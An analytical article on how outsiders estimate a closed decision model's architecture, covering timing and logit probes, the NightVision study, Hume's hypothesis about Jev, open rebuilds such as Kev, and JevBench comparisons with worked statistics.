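Ellis and colleagues evaluated NightVision on 32 open models from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families, with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token. The worst estimates, for a few ordinary models, were off by 49 to 64%.

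The study didn't test a commercial API, and doing so would be expensive. A typical target needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost about $17,000 even at Jev's low price of $0.042 per million. The method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the one that relied on logit bias. The study's largest budget corresponds to 20 billion requests, which would take more than seven months at 1,000 requests per second, so a vendor that wanted to keep its model's dimensions secret would have plenty of time to notice.

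### How response time depends on input length

Timing is more relevant to a claim of linear scaling because it can show how computation grows with input length, once inputs are long enough. For a standard transformer, that threshold can be calculated.

Consider the work that one layer does for one token:

- **Weights:** Attention uses four matrices of size d × d, and the feed-forward network uses two of size d × 4d. That makes 12d² weights, the count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so this part costs 24d² operations, whatever the length of the input.
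- **Comparisons:** Attention compares the token with each earlier one, which takes about 2d operations, and mixes in information from it, which takes another 2d. In an input of n tokens, a token has n/2 earlier ones on average, so this part costs 2nd operations.

The two parts are equal when 2nd = 24d², or n = 12d. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, that is 49,152 tokens.

The multiple of 12 depends on the model's design and on what one counts. Counting comparisons with later tokens as well gives the lower figure of 6d. A language model doesn't use those comparisons, and software that skips them halves the computation needed for comparisons, as *CWM* (2025), the report on an open coding model, explains. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gets 8d because it counts comparisons in both directions and assumes a larger feed-forward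 network with three matrices.

| Feed-forward network | Comparisons with all tokens | Comparisons with earlier tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Two matrices | 6d (24,576 tokens) | 12d (49,152 tokens) |
| Three matrices | 8d (32,768 tokens) | 16d (65,536 tokens) |

Suppose that Plover, the invented model for long contracts, were secretly an ordinary transformer with a hidden dimension of 4,096. Its service has a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds, and processing the weights takes 20 microseconds per token. If attention runs equally efficiently, the response times compare as follows with those of a truly linear model that has the same delay and the same cost per token:

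| Input tokens | Transformer | Linear model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.342 s | 0.340 s | 0.002 s |
| 8,000 | 0.486 s | 0.460 s | 0.026 s |
| 50,000 | 2.32 s | 1.30 s | 1.02 s |
| 200,000 | 20.6 s | 4.30 s | 16.3 s |

At 2,000 tokens, the difference is two milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay would hide. Showing that Plover's response time grows linearly up to 8,000 tokens would therefore provide almost no evidence about its architecture. At 200,000 tokens, the difference is too large to miss.

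To measure the curve, a tester can fit the formula

T(n) = a + bn + cn²

where T is the time until the first output token, a is the fixed delay, b is the linear cost per token and c is the quadratic part. A one-token prompt gives a good estimate of a. Subtracting it and dividing by n leaves b + cn, the average time per token. Plotted against n, this is a flat line for a linear model and a rising line for a transformer.

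In the example, the transformer takes about 40 microseconds per token with 50,000 tokens of input and 101 with 200,000. The slope c is about 0.0004 microseconds per token for each additional token of input, and the intercept b is 20 microseconds per token. Dividing b by c gives roughly 49,000, which is 12d, so in this idealized case the hidden dimension d could be calculated from timing alone.

Chips run some operations faster than others. Ellis and colleagues estimate that attention achieves only about 60% of the throughput of the feed-forward network, so its share of the time grows sooner than its share of the operations. Their formula, which counts comparisons in both directions, puts the crossover for Qwen3-8B at about 14,000 tokens, although the model's hidden dimension is 4,096. Attention's lower throughput makes the tester's job easier, but inputs of a few thousand tokens are still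 too short.

The time between output tokens could also be a clue. A transformer generates tokens more slowly as the text gets longer, while a model with a fixed-size memory doesn't. However, many transformers use techniques that let them generate each token with much less computation. Ellis and colleagues therefore measure how long a model takes to process the input, which they consider more predictable, and request only one token of output.

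### Estimating depth and size from timing

NightVision uses a simpler formula than the one above, because it keeps only the quadratic part:

T ≈ α + βLn²d

Here L is the number of layers, and α and β are constants that depend on the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues sent each model inputs of 24 different lengths, with 100 requests per length, and discarded half of the lengths so that attention dominated the rest. They estimated α and β from open models whose L and d they knew. With those constants and an estimate of d, they could solve the formula for the target model's L.

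For the number of parameters, NightVision then assumes that the model is built like Meta's Llama models. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of v tokens, the formula simplifies to

P ≈ 2vd + 13Ld²

This formula gives the correct size for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that supplied the proportions. The model's 32 layers, hidden dimension of 4,096 and vocabulary of 128,256 tokens give 8.03 billion parameters. But the formula gives only 3.2 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters. That is close to the 3.4 billion the model uses for each token, but it leaves out the rest. Ellis and colleagues looked up the right proportions for each model they tested where they could, which an outsider can't do when the design is secret.

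Even starting from the true hidden dimension, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. With an error that large, a 32-layer model could be estimated to have 15 layers or 49. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which were off by 16% for layers and 14% for parameters. For models below 3 billion parameters, the error was often more than 100%. Two larger Granite models also gave poor results because they accept only 4,096 tokens, too few for attention to dominate.

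Sending more requests barely reduced the errors, so they probably come from the formula rather than from noise. The method worked about as well when the reference models and the target ran on different types of Nvidia chip, but this required timing other models on the target's hardware to calibrate the comparison. If a startup offers only one model and runs it on unknown chips, that calibration may be impossible.

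### What can distort the timings

Ellis and colleagues ran every model on a machine they controlled. A customer of a commercial API has to deal with several things that change response times without any change in the model:

| Cause | Effect on the curve | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | The service reuses earlier work on text it has already seen, so long inputs look cheap | Start every prompt with new random text |
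| Batching | Requests wait for other customers' requests and share chips with them | Repeat the test at different hours and compare the fastest responses |
| Hardware | More or faster chips for long inputs can hide quadratic growth | Get the vendor to fix the hardware |
| Network delay | Each request has a fixed delay, and longer inputs take longer to upload | Subtract the time for a one-token prompt and test from a nearby server |
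| Routing | Long inputs may go to a different model from short ones | Look for jumps in the curve |

Prompt caching can distort timing tests and is easy to overlook. Ellis and colleagues built their timing prompts by repeating a fixed passage. Anyone who used this procedure on a commercial service that caches prompts might measure the effect of the cache rather than the speed of the model.

Hardware is the hardest to rule out. Suppose Wexcombe runs short inputs on one chip but splits any input of 200,000 tokens perfectly across eight. The 20.3 seconds of computation in the example then shrink to about 2.5, and the customer gets a response after 2.8 seconds. Since 50,000 tokens take 2.3 seconds on one chip, four times the text takes only about 20% more time, and an ordinary transformer appears to scale better than linearly. Serving customers this way isn't dishonest, but it makes the curve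 useless as evidence about the architecture.

Customers usually can't even tell whether two requests ran on the same hardware. Finlayson and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's API the same request and got several different sets of probabilities, which they suggest came from copies of the model running on different hardware.

### What would these methods return for a new design?

All of these methods estimate numbers within a design that the tester has assumed. For example, they can estimate a model's width or depth if it is a transformer. To test a claim like TypeSafe's or Subquadratic's, the tester would also need to know what these methods return for a model that isn't one.

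The rank test would often give the same result for different architectures, because it depends only on the last step, in which the model multiplies a vector by a matrix to get the logits. Finlayson and colleagues note that any neural network could come before that step. The test could therefore find a rank of 4,096 for both a transformer and a model with a fixed-size memory, without showing whether either one uses attention.

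The rank might not reveal the hidden dimension of a model with a different output step. For example, a model that predicts single bytes has only 256 possible outputs, so the rank can't exceed 256 even if the hidden dimension is 4,096. Jev returns probabilities only for the options the customer lists, which is one reason Hume needed other clues when trying to infer its design.

Timing is more sensitive to the design. In NightVision's results, the response times of the Qwen3.5 models, which mix full and linear attention, didn't fit the formula that worked for the other models. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the Qwen3.5 models needed separate constants, and they knew why because Alibaba had published the architecture. Without that information, they would have gotten the wrong number of layers from the formula. The standard constants make a model with full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers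 look like it has about 8 layers, and a fully linear model look like it has none.

A careful tester could notice the problem by combining evidence from the model's outputs and its response times. If the outputs suggest a hidden dimension of 4,096, the quadratic part of a standard transformer's computation should equal the linear part at about 49,000 tokens, after adjusting for how fast the hardware runs attention. In a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers, the two would be equal at roughly four times that length, assuming the linear computation per token stays about the same. Such a large mismatch would show that the model isn't a standard transformer on standard hardware. It wouldn't show what the model is instead, because a transformer whose layers mostly look at nearby tokens could produce a similar timing curve.

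Timing can count against a claim more easily than it can support one. Suppose a vendor says that its model has no quadratic part and agrees to keep the hardware fixed. If the time per token keeps rising up to a million tokens, that casts serious doubt on the claim. If the time per token stays flat, the model may be linear, or it may be an ordinary transformer with a search step in front.

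## What did 10,000 queries reveal about Jev's design?

On September 17, 2026, three days after TypeSafe announced Jev, Hume published a long essay on how the model probably works. He had sent it about 10,000 requests to test, among other things, how response times changed with input length and what happened when he reordered the questions. He also used OpenAI's model Astra to help search TypeSafe's documentation and earlier research, so his conclusions rest only partly on the queries.

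Hume thinks that Jev is a pretrained transformer that TypeSafe adapted to make decisions. His hypothesis has seven parts:

1. Jev reads probabilities directly from its internal vectors and then stops, without generating any text.
2. It processes the state (the text or data that the questions are about) once, and every question uses the result. The questions can't see each other.
3. The underlying transformer is causal, which means that each token can draw only on the tokens before it.
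4. The options within a question influence each other before Jev chooses.
5. TypeSafe trained the probabilities against actual outcomes, and Jev calculates its confidence scores from them.
6. The transformer is a sparse mixture of experts, so only some of its feed-forward networks run for each token.
7. The serving software runs all the questions together as a batch.

Hume calls all of this quite speculative and tries to separate what TypeSafe published, what he observed and what he inferred. He is least sure of the mixture of experts and considers the shared processing and direct readout much better supported.

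The best-supported findings about Jev's design are also the closest to what TypeSafe had already said. Almeida wrote in the launch post that Jev gives up text generation and returns all its outputs in a single query. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) describes Jev as judging each question in isolation against the same state. An outsider could therefore have guessed much of the design's outline without sending any queries.

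### Why one pass saves time

A language model first processes the whole input, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. Hume points out that causal attention doesn't slow down prefill. It limits which tokens each token can use information from, but all the input tokens are already known, so the chip can process them in parallel within each layer. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before, and Jev skips this stage in Hume's proposed design.

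Jev's design saves a lot of steps. *What Is Jev, and Can You Run One on Your Own GPU?* (Bartlett, 2026) describes ordinary language models writing about twenty tokens of brackets, quotation marks and field names to deliver a one-word answer. Fifty such answers would take 1,000 tokens, and so 1,000 runs of the model in a row. At 10 milliseconds per run, that adds ten seconds.

Sharing the state saves computation as well. A transformer stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed in a key-value cache, and in Hume's design every question reads the same cache. Suppose a customer asks fifty questions about an incident report of 10,000 tokens, and each question takes 100 tokens, including its options:

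| | Fifty separate requests | One request with a shared state |
|---|---|---|
| State tokens processed | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Question tokens processed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total tokens processed | 505,000 | 15,000 |
| Pairs of tokens that attention compares | 2.55 billion | 100 million |

Sharing reduces tokens by a factor of 34 and comparisons by a factor of 25. For a state of S tokens and Q questions of q tokens each, separate requests process Q(S + q) tokens in total, while a shared request processes S + Qq.

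The saving is much smaller when the state is short. In Rafe and Das's study of car crashes, a typical report had 89 tokens and the 27 questions had about 3,450 in total. Separate requests would have processed about 5,850 tokens per report, only 1.7 times as many as a shared request.

Isolating the questions contributes little to these savings. If each of the fifty questions in the example could also attend to the ones before it, the model would compare 112 million pairs of tokens instead of 100 million. Isolation is probably more useful for making each answer independent of whatever else the customer asks. But it also allows answers to contradict each other, as they did when Jev found no medical episode in a crash report and then named one.

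An ordinary language model can save time in both ways. Many services already cache text that several requests share. *NOT JEV*, an independent browser demo, reads the probabilities of up to 20 options from small open models without generating text.

### What the response times can show

Copes (2026) writes in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* that adding a fourth question to a three-question request barely changes Jev's response time. This fits Hume's direct readout, shared state and batch scheduling, but TypeSafe could get the same result with an ordinary model. It could copy the state into a separate prompt for each question and send the prompts to many copies of the model, each of which returns one token. The customer would wait about as long as for a single question, though TypeSafe would do far more computation.

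Jev's length limits are another clue. Botmonster Tech reports that a request can have up to 64,000 tokens, but the state and the longest question together can have only 32,000. Those limits would make sense if each question sees only itself and the state, but also if each question is sent with the state as a separate prompt to a model with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

A tester could give the options long names to find out whether Jev writes its answers. A model that spells out its choice needs more time for a twenty-word option than for a one-word one. A model that reads probabilities directly needs only the time to process the extra words as input, so moving those words into the state should make little difference. However, this test could not distinguish such a model from one that writes a one-letter code in place of the option's name. Deußer and colleagues used codes like that to get probabilities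 from Qwen.

Isolation is easier to test. One question could mention that the customer's name is Ana, and another could ask whether the customer is called Ana, when the state doesn't include a name. If the first question raises the probability of "yes" in the second, the questions aren't isolated. Reordering the questions is a less sensitive test, because the answers might stay the same in any order even if the questions aren't isolated. But even perfect isolation would be as consistent with separate prompts as with Hume's branches.

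Batch scheduling is the hardest of these parts to check from outside. It is also part of the serving software, not the architecture, so TypeSafe could change it overnight without altering the model.

### Is there a causal transformer inside?

Response times are better evidence of the kind of model when the state is long. In a standard causal transformer with a hidden dimension of 4,096, attention's comparisons between tokens take as much computation as everything else combined when the state is about 49,000 tokens long. At Jev's limit of 32,000 tokens, they would add about 65% to the rest of the computation. The time per token would then be about 65% higher than for a very short state, if the same hardware ran both parts equally efficiently.

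A tester should be able to measure an increase of that size after subtracting the fixed delay. Finding one would be evidence against a model that relies entirely on a fixed-size memory, because such a model's time per token should stay constant. But it wouldn't show that the attention is causal.

The obvious alternative is an encoder, a transformer in which each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known example, and researchers have used such models for classification ever since. An encoder could process the state once and reuse the result for every question, as in Hume's design. Its response times would also rise with the square of the input length.

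The best argument that Jev uses a causal model is that TypeSafe would probably want to build on a strong pretrained language model, and most of the strongest are causal. This is a sensible guess about what an engineering team would do rather than an observation about Jev. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) also calls his account of Jev's method an educated guess.

### Do the options influence each other?

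This part of the hypothesis allows a more precise test. Suppose Jev gives the following probabilities for which team should handle a support ticket, and the tester then removes "sales" from the list:

| | Billing | Technical | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Without sales, if Jev scores each option separately | 0.67 | 0.33 | |
| Without sales, if the options interact (one possible result) | 0.80 | 0.20 | |

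If Jev scores each option on its own and then rescales the scores to add up to one, billing must stay twice as likely as technical. If the ratio changes by more than rounding can explain, the options influence each other.

A changed ratio would rule out separate scoring, but Jev could still be an ordinary language model that sees all the options in its prompt, as a chatbot does when it answers a multiple-choice question.

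The order of the options could be another clue. In a causal model, later options can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so an option's position in the list might affect its probability. Jev always predicted a 1 in the die test that Islam quoted. Listing the faces in a different order would show whether the number or its position led to that result. A position effect would fit a causal model, though encoders can also learn position biases.

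### Training and size

Hume's claim that TypeSafe trained the probabilities against outcomes follows the company's own description of its training method, RLCD. The actual reward is secret, but a simple example shows how such training can work. Suppose the model pays a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the probability it gives to an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right 70% of the time, the average penalties are:

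- 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if the model says 90%
- 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it says 70%

The model does best by giving the true frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. The standard penalty for training a classifier, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer, is also a proper scoring rule. A model can therefore learn calibrated probabilities without reinforcement learning, and good calibration wouldn't show that TypeSafe used a new method.

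Jev's calibration isn't unusual enough to suggest a new architecture either. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, its average error was almost the same as that of Qwen, which TypeSafe hadn't trained. In Huxiu's interview *对话Jev创始人* (2026), Jev's founder, Almeida, argues that training on human preferences distorts models' probabilities by pushing them toward the answers people most want to hear. He also admits that Jev's own calibration and reliability still have clear room for improvement.

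The confidence score is easier to investigate. Jev returns it with the probabilities, and Hume thinks Jev calculates it from them. A tester could collect thousands of answers and look for pairs with the same probabilities. If their confidence scores always match, apart from rounding, Jev probably uses a fixed formula. If the scores differ, something else must contribute to them, perhaps an output that TypeSafe trained separately. This would be a solid finding, but it would concern a few lines of code rather than the model's main design.

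The evidence that Jev is a mixture of experts is the weakest. Such models can store a lot of knowledge while doing little computation per token. Hume argues that the design is especially useful for a product like Jev and has fewer drawbacks there than in a chatbot, so it "would be weird" if TypeSafe hadn't chosen it.

That is a reason to expect a mixture of experts, but it doesn't show that Jev contains one. Jev is fast, cheap and accurate on many simple tasks, but a small ordinary transformer with excellent training data could be too. Without knowing the hardware, an outsider can't work out from response times how many parameters Jev uses, and the ones it leaves idle are even harder to detect.

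### A new architecture or a classifier?

The launch started an argument about whether Jev was new. Hume quotes a post on X that dismissed Jev: "12 million views for a JSON classifier? Yeah, we're in a bubble." He thinks most such reactions miss the point, because businesses already use language models for fraud screening and moderation, and pay for the confidence figures these models write out, which nobody has validated.

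Raschka first thought he could easily build something like Jev himself, but then found that it worked better than he expected. He calls it essentially a text classifier, but not "just" one. For a narrow, well-defined problem, he expects a special-purpose classifier to be at least as good, as fast and as cheap, but Jev is much more general.

A traditional spam filter counts the words in an email and learns from labelled examples how strongly each word suggests spam. It ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" as identical. It also must be retrained on new examples whenever the categories change. Jev accepts new categories, described in plain language, with every request. If Hume is right, Jev can do this because it contains a pretrained language model, which would make both Raschka and the post on X partly right.

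Hume's hypothesis doesn't strictly contradict Almeida's claim of a "new model architecture". A transformer with a different output step and with attention blocked between questions performs a different computation from a standard one, so a company could call it a new architecture. But the change would be much smaller than those in some models that nobody presents as a break with the transformer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, for example, use linear attention in most of their layers, whereas Hume's version of Jev could keep every layer of an existing model.

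The launch post makes the claim harder to interpret because it lists the architecture, the "parallel sampler" and RLCD as three separate innovations. In Hume's account, the direct readout and the parallel questions explain most of what is unusual about Jev, and both could count as parts of the sampler. Either Almeida described some of the same work twice, or Jev contains another change that Hume didn't find. The queries can't rule out another change, because an outsider with API access would probably not notice a new kind of layer if it gave similar answers at a similar speed.

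If Hume is right, most of the novelty lies in the combination of known parts and perhaps in the training. This is consistent with the Huxiu interview, in which Almeida says the industry pays too much attention to computing power and architecture and underrates the definition of the task and the data. He considers finding the right training objective the scarce skill. He could believe this and still have built a new architecture, but his views suggest that the architecture isn't what he values most in Jev.

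### Repeating the probes

TypeSafe doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed or disputed Hume's account, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of his probes. Cost can't be the reason, since even 10,000 requests of the maximum length, 64,000 tokens, would cost about $27 at TypeSafe's list price. They would take about 43 minutes under the rate limits that Botmonster Tech reports.

Anyone who repeats the probes should record which version of Jev they tested. In Copes's example, the request is for the latest version, and the response lists it as 1.13.0. If a later version gave different results, Hume's observations could still have been right at the time, because TypeSafe might have changed the model or its serving software since then.

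Running the same probes on models whose design is known would be even more useful. A tester could set up an open causal transformer the way Hume describes, set up an encoder to do the same job, and compare both with Jev. If only the causal model matched Jev's response times and its reactions to changed options, that would be evidence for Hume's account. If both matched, the tester couldn't use these probes to tell which design Jev has, no matter how many queries they sent.

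## What does it show when open models nearly match Jev?

Hume tried to work out Jev's design from its behaviour. Other developers have built open models that do the same job with conventional parts. If one of these models performs about as well as Jev, Jev's results may not depend on a new architecture, even if Jev has one.

Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 GitHub repositories exploring Jev within five days of the launch, though not all of them were rebuilds. By early October, a tracker run by an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face listed 66 projects, according to *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a roundup on the Korean forum PyTorchKR. Half of them (33) train an existing open model to make decisions, 18 use an existing model without training it further, and four use diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of an answer in parallel. The other 11 are explanations,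 benchmarks and claims that the idea is older than Jev.

According to the tracker, the training-free projects reproduce Jev's speed and question-and-answer format, but not its training or calibration. By its assessment, the trained projects are closer, though none implements RLCD, TypeSafe's secret training method.

### Reading an answer from one run

The training-free method is the one that Deußer and colleagues used to get probabilities from Qwen. It needs only an ordinary open model and access to its logits. Suppose a customer has reset a password but still can't log in, and a program has to choose a team:

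1. The program writes the state, the question and the options into a prompt, with a letter for each option. The prompt ends where the model would write its chosen letter.
2. The model runs once and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The program keeps the logits for the letters A, B and C and ignores the rest.
4. It raises e to the power of each of the three logits and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

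| Option | Logit | Logit minus 15 | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Account access | 15 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| B. Billing | 13 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| C. Technical fault | 12 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.042 |

Subtracting 15 from each logit keeps the numbers small and doesn't change the result.

Reading the answer this way can be much faster. Bartlett cites one developer who cut Gemma 4 12B's response time from 3.5 seconds to 300 milliseconds, and another who reports a speed-up of 5.6 to 7 times on a task with 28 fields. Both figures are self-reported, but they are plausible because the model skips the slow step of writing out the answer.

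Researchers already use the same readout to grade language models on multiple-choice questions. *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench*, for example, contains the option logits of 25 models on 49,931 questions.

The method has a weakness that the table doesn't show. The result depends only on the differences between the three logits, so account access gets 84.4% whether the three letters together had 95% of the model's original probability or 1%. In the second case, the model was far more likely to write something else, perhaps that the message doesn't contain enough information. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, a demo that uses this method, warns that its probabilities are not calibrated confidence for this reason.

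### Kev, a trained rebuild

The software engineer Jared Palmer released the first version of Kev within days of Jev's launch and based it on the design in Hume's essay. PyTorchKR's *kev* (2026) explains how it works. Kev starts from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. It puts the state and all the questions into one sequence of tokens, and a mask prevents each question from drawing on the others. A small output component then compares each option with a special "decision" token, and Kev converts the resulting scores into probabilities without generating any text.

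Kev is therefore a working version of much of what Hume proposed. It also accepts requests in TypeSafe's format, so a customer can switch from Jev by changing the address their program sends requests to.

Palmer released the weights for three sizes of Kev, the training code and the evaluation data. The largest model, Kev-9B, has about nine billion parameters. *Qwen3.5の上に乗せた「小さな意思決定モデル」Kevが公開された* (technews, 2026), citing the project's README file, reports that it got 82.2% of development questions right, 3.5 percentage points less than Jev. The questions came from sources that weren't in Kev's training data, but developers use development questions to choose between versions of a model, so the comparison if anything favours Kev.

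Kev-9B got 85.2% on a separate test set, almost the same as Jev's 85.7% on the development questions. But Palmer never ran Jev on the test set, so these two numbers can't be compared. Hermes (2026), in *Kev-9B*, makes this mistake with an earlier version's test score. (A language model writes that blog.)

Kev's biggest weaknesses are date arithmetic and general knowledge. Hermes reports that Kev scored 74% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, against Jev's 90%. Deußer and colleagues suspected that Jev had seen MMLU questions in training, so part of that gap may be unrelated to either model's design.

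Palmer has also tried to stop Kev from favoring one option without evidence, a problem that Jev shares. In a second round of training, he included cases with the relevant evidence removed and taught Kev to spread its probability evenly over the options. An even spread would be the right response to the die test, in which Jev always picked face 1.

According to Hermes, an automated research loop trained the current Kev family overnight for about $475. That is too little to produce most of Kev's abilities, which must come from the Qwen models Alibaba had already trained.

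### JevBench

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) compares Jev with many of the rebuilds. Version 1.2 of its benchmark, JevBench, scored 21 systems on 534 decisions on September 20. It gives each system four scores from 0 to 100, for intelligence, calibration, speed and cost. The total is their geometric mean, which means multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root. For Jev, that is

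(90.4 × 82.7 × 83.3 × 52.0)^(1/4) = 75.4

SemIf, a training-free project that uses the open model Qwen3.5-4B, came second:

| | Jev | SemIf | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| Calibration | 83 | 73 | −10 |
| Speed | 83 | 84 | +1 |
| Cost | 52 | 59 | +7 |
| **JevBench score** | **75.4** | **74.7** | **−0.7** |

SemIf nearly tied Jev in the total because its lower price made up for worse answers, so the near tie doesn't mean that SemIf was nearly as accurate and as well calibrated. The intelligence score is a weighted average of accuracy on easy, standard, answer-judging and hard questions. Given the number of questions of each kind, Jev's intelligence score has a standard error of about one point, so the four-point gap between the two models' scores is probably real.

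SemIf's price is also an estimate. Benchmark Heaven had no bill for it and assumed a large hosting company would charge about $0.022 per 1,000 decisions, compared with $0.040 for Jev. At Jev's price, SemIf's total would have been about 72.4. The published figures imply that the cost score drops by roughly 30 points for each tenfold rise in price, so a price 20% below the estimate would have put SemIf slightly ahead. The speed scores also depend on an assumption, because Benchmark Heaven doubled the response times of self-hosted systems and demos to imitate a busy service.

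A model's score can rise without any change in its architecture, because the score also depends on price. The service classifier.dev scored 84.8, nine points above Jev, although its fast version is Jev, according to its own website. Most of the difference came from a subscription that works out at $0.0033 per 1,000 decisions if a customer uses the full daily allowance. Benchmark Heaven left the service out of the ranking.

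Two conventional language models that write out their answers beat Jev on both intelligence and calibration. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 on intelligence and 90 on calibration, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 96 and 97. They cost about 6 and 15 times as much as Jev, respectively, which lowered their ranking. Jev's advantage on these tasks is getting fairly good answers cheaply.

By October 5, Jev had fallen to third on JevBench with 72.1, behind Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B (73.2), according to the PyTorchKR roundup. Jev's score had changed by more than three points since September, so the September and October tables aren't directly comparable. No open model had passed Jev by then on the Jev Decision Index, a leaderboard that doesn't count price or speed, but Gemma 4 31B came within 0.6 points without extra training.

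### How much can 102 cases tell?

NOT JEV compared three open models with Jev's published result on the same 102 public cases from TypeSafe. Qwen3.5 4B scored 84.5% with the training-free readout, and Jev scored 88.3%. The gap of 3.8 percentage points is about four cases.

To see whether chance could explain it, treat each case as either right or wrong. The standard error of a score p on n cases is then

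√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error is 3.6 percentage points for Qwen and 3.2 for Jev. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.6² + 3.2²), or about 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval would then extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from 5.6 points in Qwen's favour to 13.2 in Jev's.

The result is therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a substantial lead for Jev. These cases are not enough to conclude either that Jev is better or that the open model has caught up. With independent samples, each model would need about 620 cases before the interval around a 3.8-point gap excluded zero.

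This calculation is a little rough. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 102, so the scores probably include partial credit, which usually makes the error smaller. The two models also answered the same cases, so their errors aren't independent. A better analysis would ignore every case where both were right or both were wrong and look at the remainder:

| Cases only Jev got right | Cases only Qwen got right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
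|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 13% |
| 8 | 4 | 39% |
| 12 | 8 | 50% |

NOT JEV doesn't list the answers case by case, so any of these rows could be correct. But even the row most favourable to Jev does not reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

The same 102 cases are enough to detect large differences. MiniCPM5 2B scored 63.7%, almost 25 points below Jev, a gap of more than four standard errors. Qwen3 0.6B scored 40.7%. NOT JEV doesn't claim that any of its models matches Jev.

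The percentages also measure only agreement with TypeSafe's reference answers. If those answers come from larger models, as they did in TypeSafe's own evaluation, a model could lose points for a correct answer where the larger models were wrong.

### From a match to the architecture

If a conventional transformer does a set of tasks as well as Jev, those tasks don't require a new architecture, whatever Jev uses. Of the five kinds of claim in a launch post, this most affects the claim about credit, since the new architecture is harder to defend as the reason for the performance.

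SemIf, Kev and the model in the NOT JEV demo nearly match Jev's accuracy on these tasks, which shows only that a conventional design is enough for most of it. Any benefit from a new architecture still looks small, at least on short questions in English.

The argument also has to cover all the properties a vendor claims, taken together. TypeSafe sells accuracy together with speed and a low price, and an open model that matches only the accuracy does not test the claims about speed and price. hev mind's *Jev has company* (2026) gives an example from reranking, the task of sorting search results by relevance. Perplexity's pplx-decider, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 0.5015 when choosing among 30 documents, and Jev scored 0.5009. Lin (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, also found that both models beat several older rerankers on average.

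But Jev gives each document its own score. When pplx-decider had to do the same, it matched Jev's quality but took about 2 seconds per query, compared with Jev's 0.19, and cost $11.59 per 1,000 queries, compared with $0.54. That comparison doesn't show that a conventional design can match both Jev's quality and its speed. SemIf is better evidence for that because it was about as fast as Jev on JevBench, though its speed score may be based on an adjusted response time.

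As with any similarity in behaviour, none of this establishes that Jev uses the same design as the rebuilds. A close match should nevertheless shift one's opinion a little, because it is somewhat more likely if Jev is an adapted transformer. Suppose someone starts out undecided, and expects good rebuilds within weeks with 90% probability if Jev is an adapted transformer and 60% if it is something new. After seeing the rebuilds, this person should consider an adapted transformer 60% likely:

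0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The numbers are invented, but the shift would be small for anyone who thinks a truly new model could have close conventional rivals.

These comparisons missed Jev's ability to process images. The PyTorchKR roundup explains that an image version of JevBench left Jev out because its API didn't accept images. When TypeSafe AI released version 1.14.0, it revealed that the previous version had been "multimodal all along", though customers had no way to send it images. A rebuild could have matched Jev on every text question without anyone learning that Jev had this ability.

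### What could explain the remaining gap?

Someone who believes in Jev's new architecture could point to the few points by which most rebuilds still trail it. However, changes that need no secret architecture have produced much larger differences:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger base model, same readout (Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3.5 4B) | Score on the 102 cases | 40.7% | 84.5% |
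| Training for decisions (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | Accuracy on typed decisions | 36% | 73% |
| Another rebuild on the same base model (open-alternative-jev to SemIf, both on Qwen3.5-4B) | JevBench intelligence | 76 | 86 |

The second row comes from PyTorchKR's post on Unsloth (2026), a tool for training open models. Unsloth added a small output component to the model and trained it with a LoRA adapter. The 73% is close to the dataset's maximum possible score, which its author puts at 73.5% because another model wrote the reference answers. On Banking77, a dataset of bank messages, the same model improved from 7% to 74%, not far below the 80% Jev scored in outside tests.

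Even a comparison between two versions of the same rebuild can be hard to interpret. Hermes reports that Kev-9B beat its predecessor, Kev-8B, by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 11.7, after Palmer replaced only the base model. That is about twice the gap between Kev-9B and Jev. The new base, Qwen3.5, uses linear attention in most layers, but it also differs from Qwen3 in its training and slightly in its size. So nobody can say how much of the gain came from the architecture, even though both models' weights are public.

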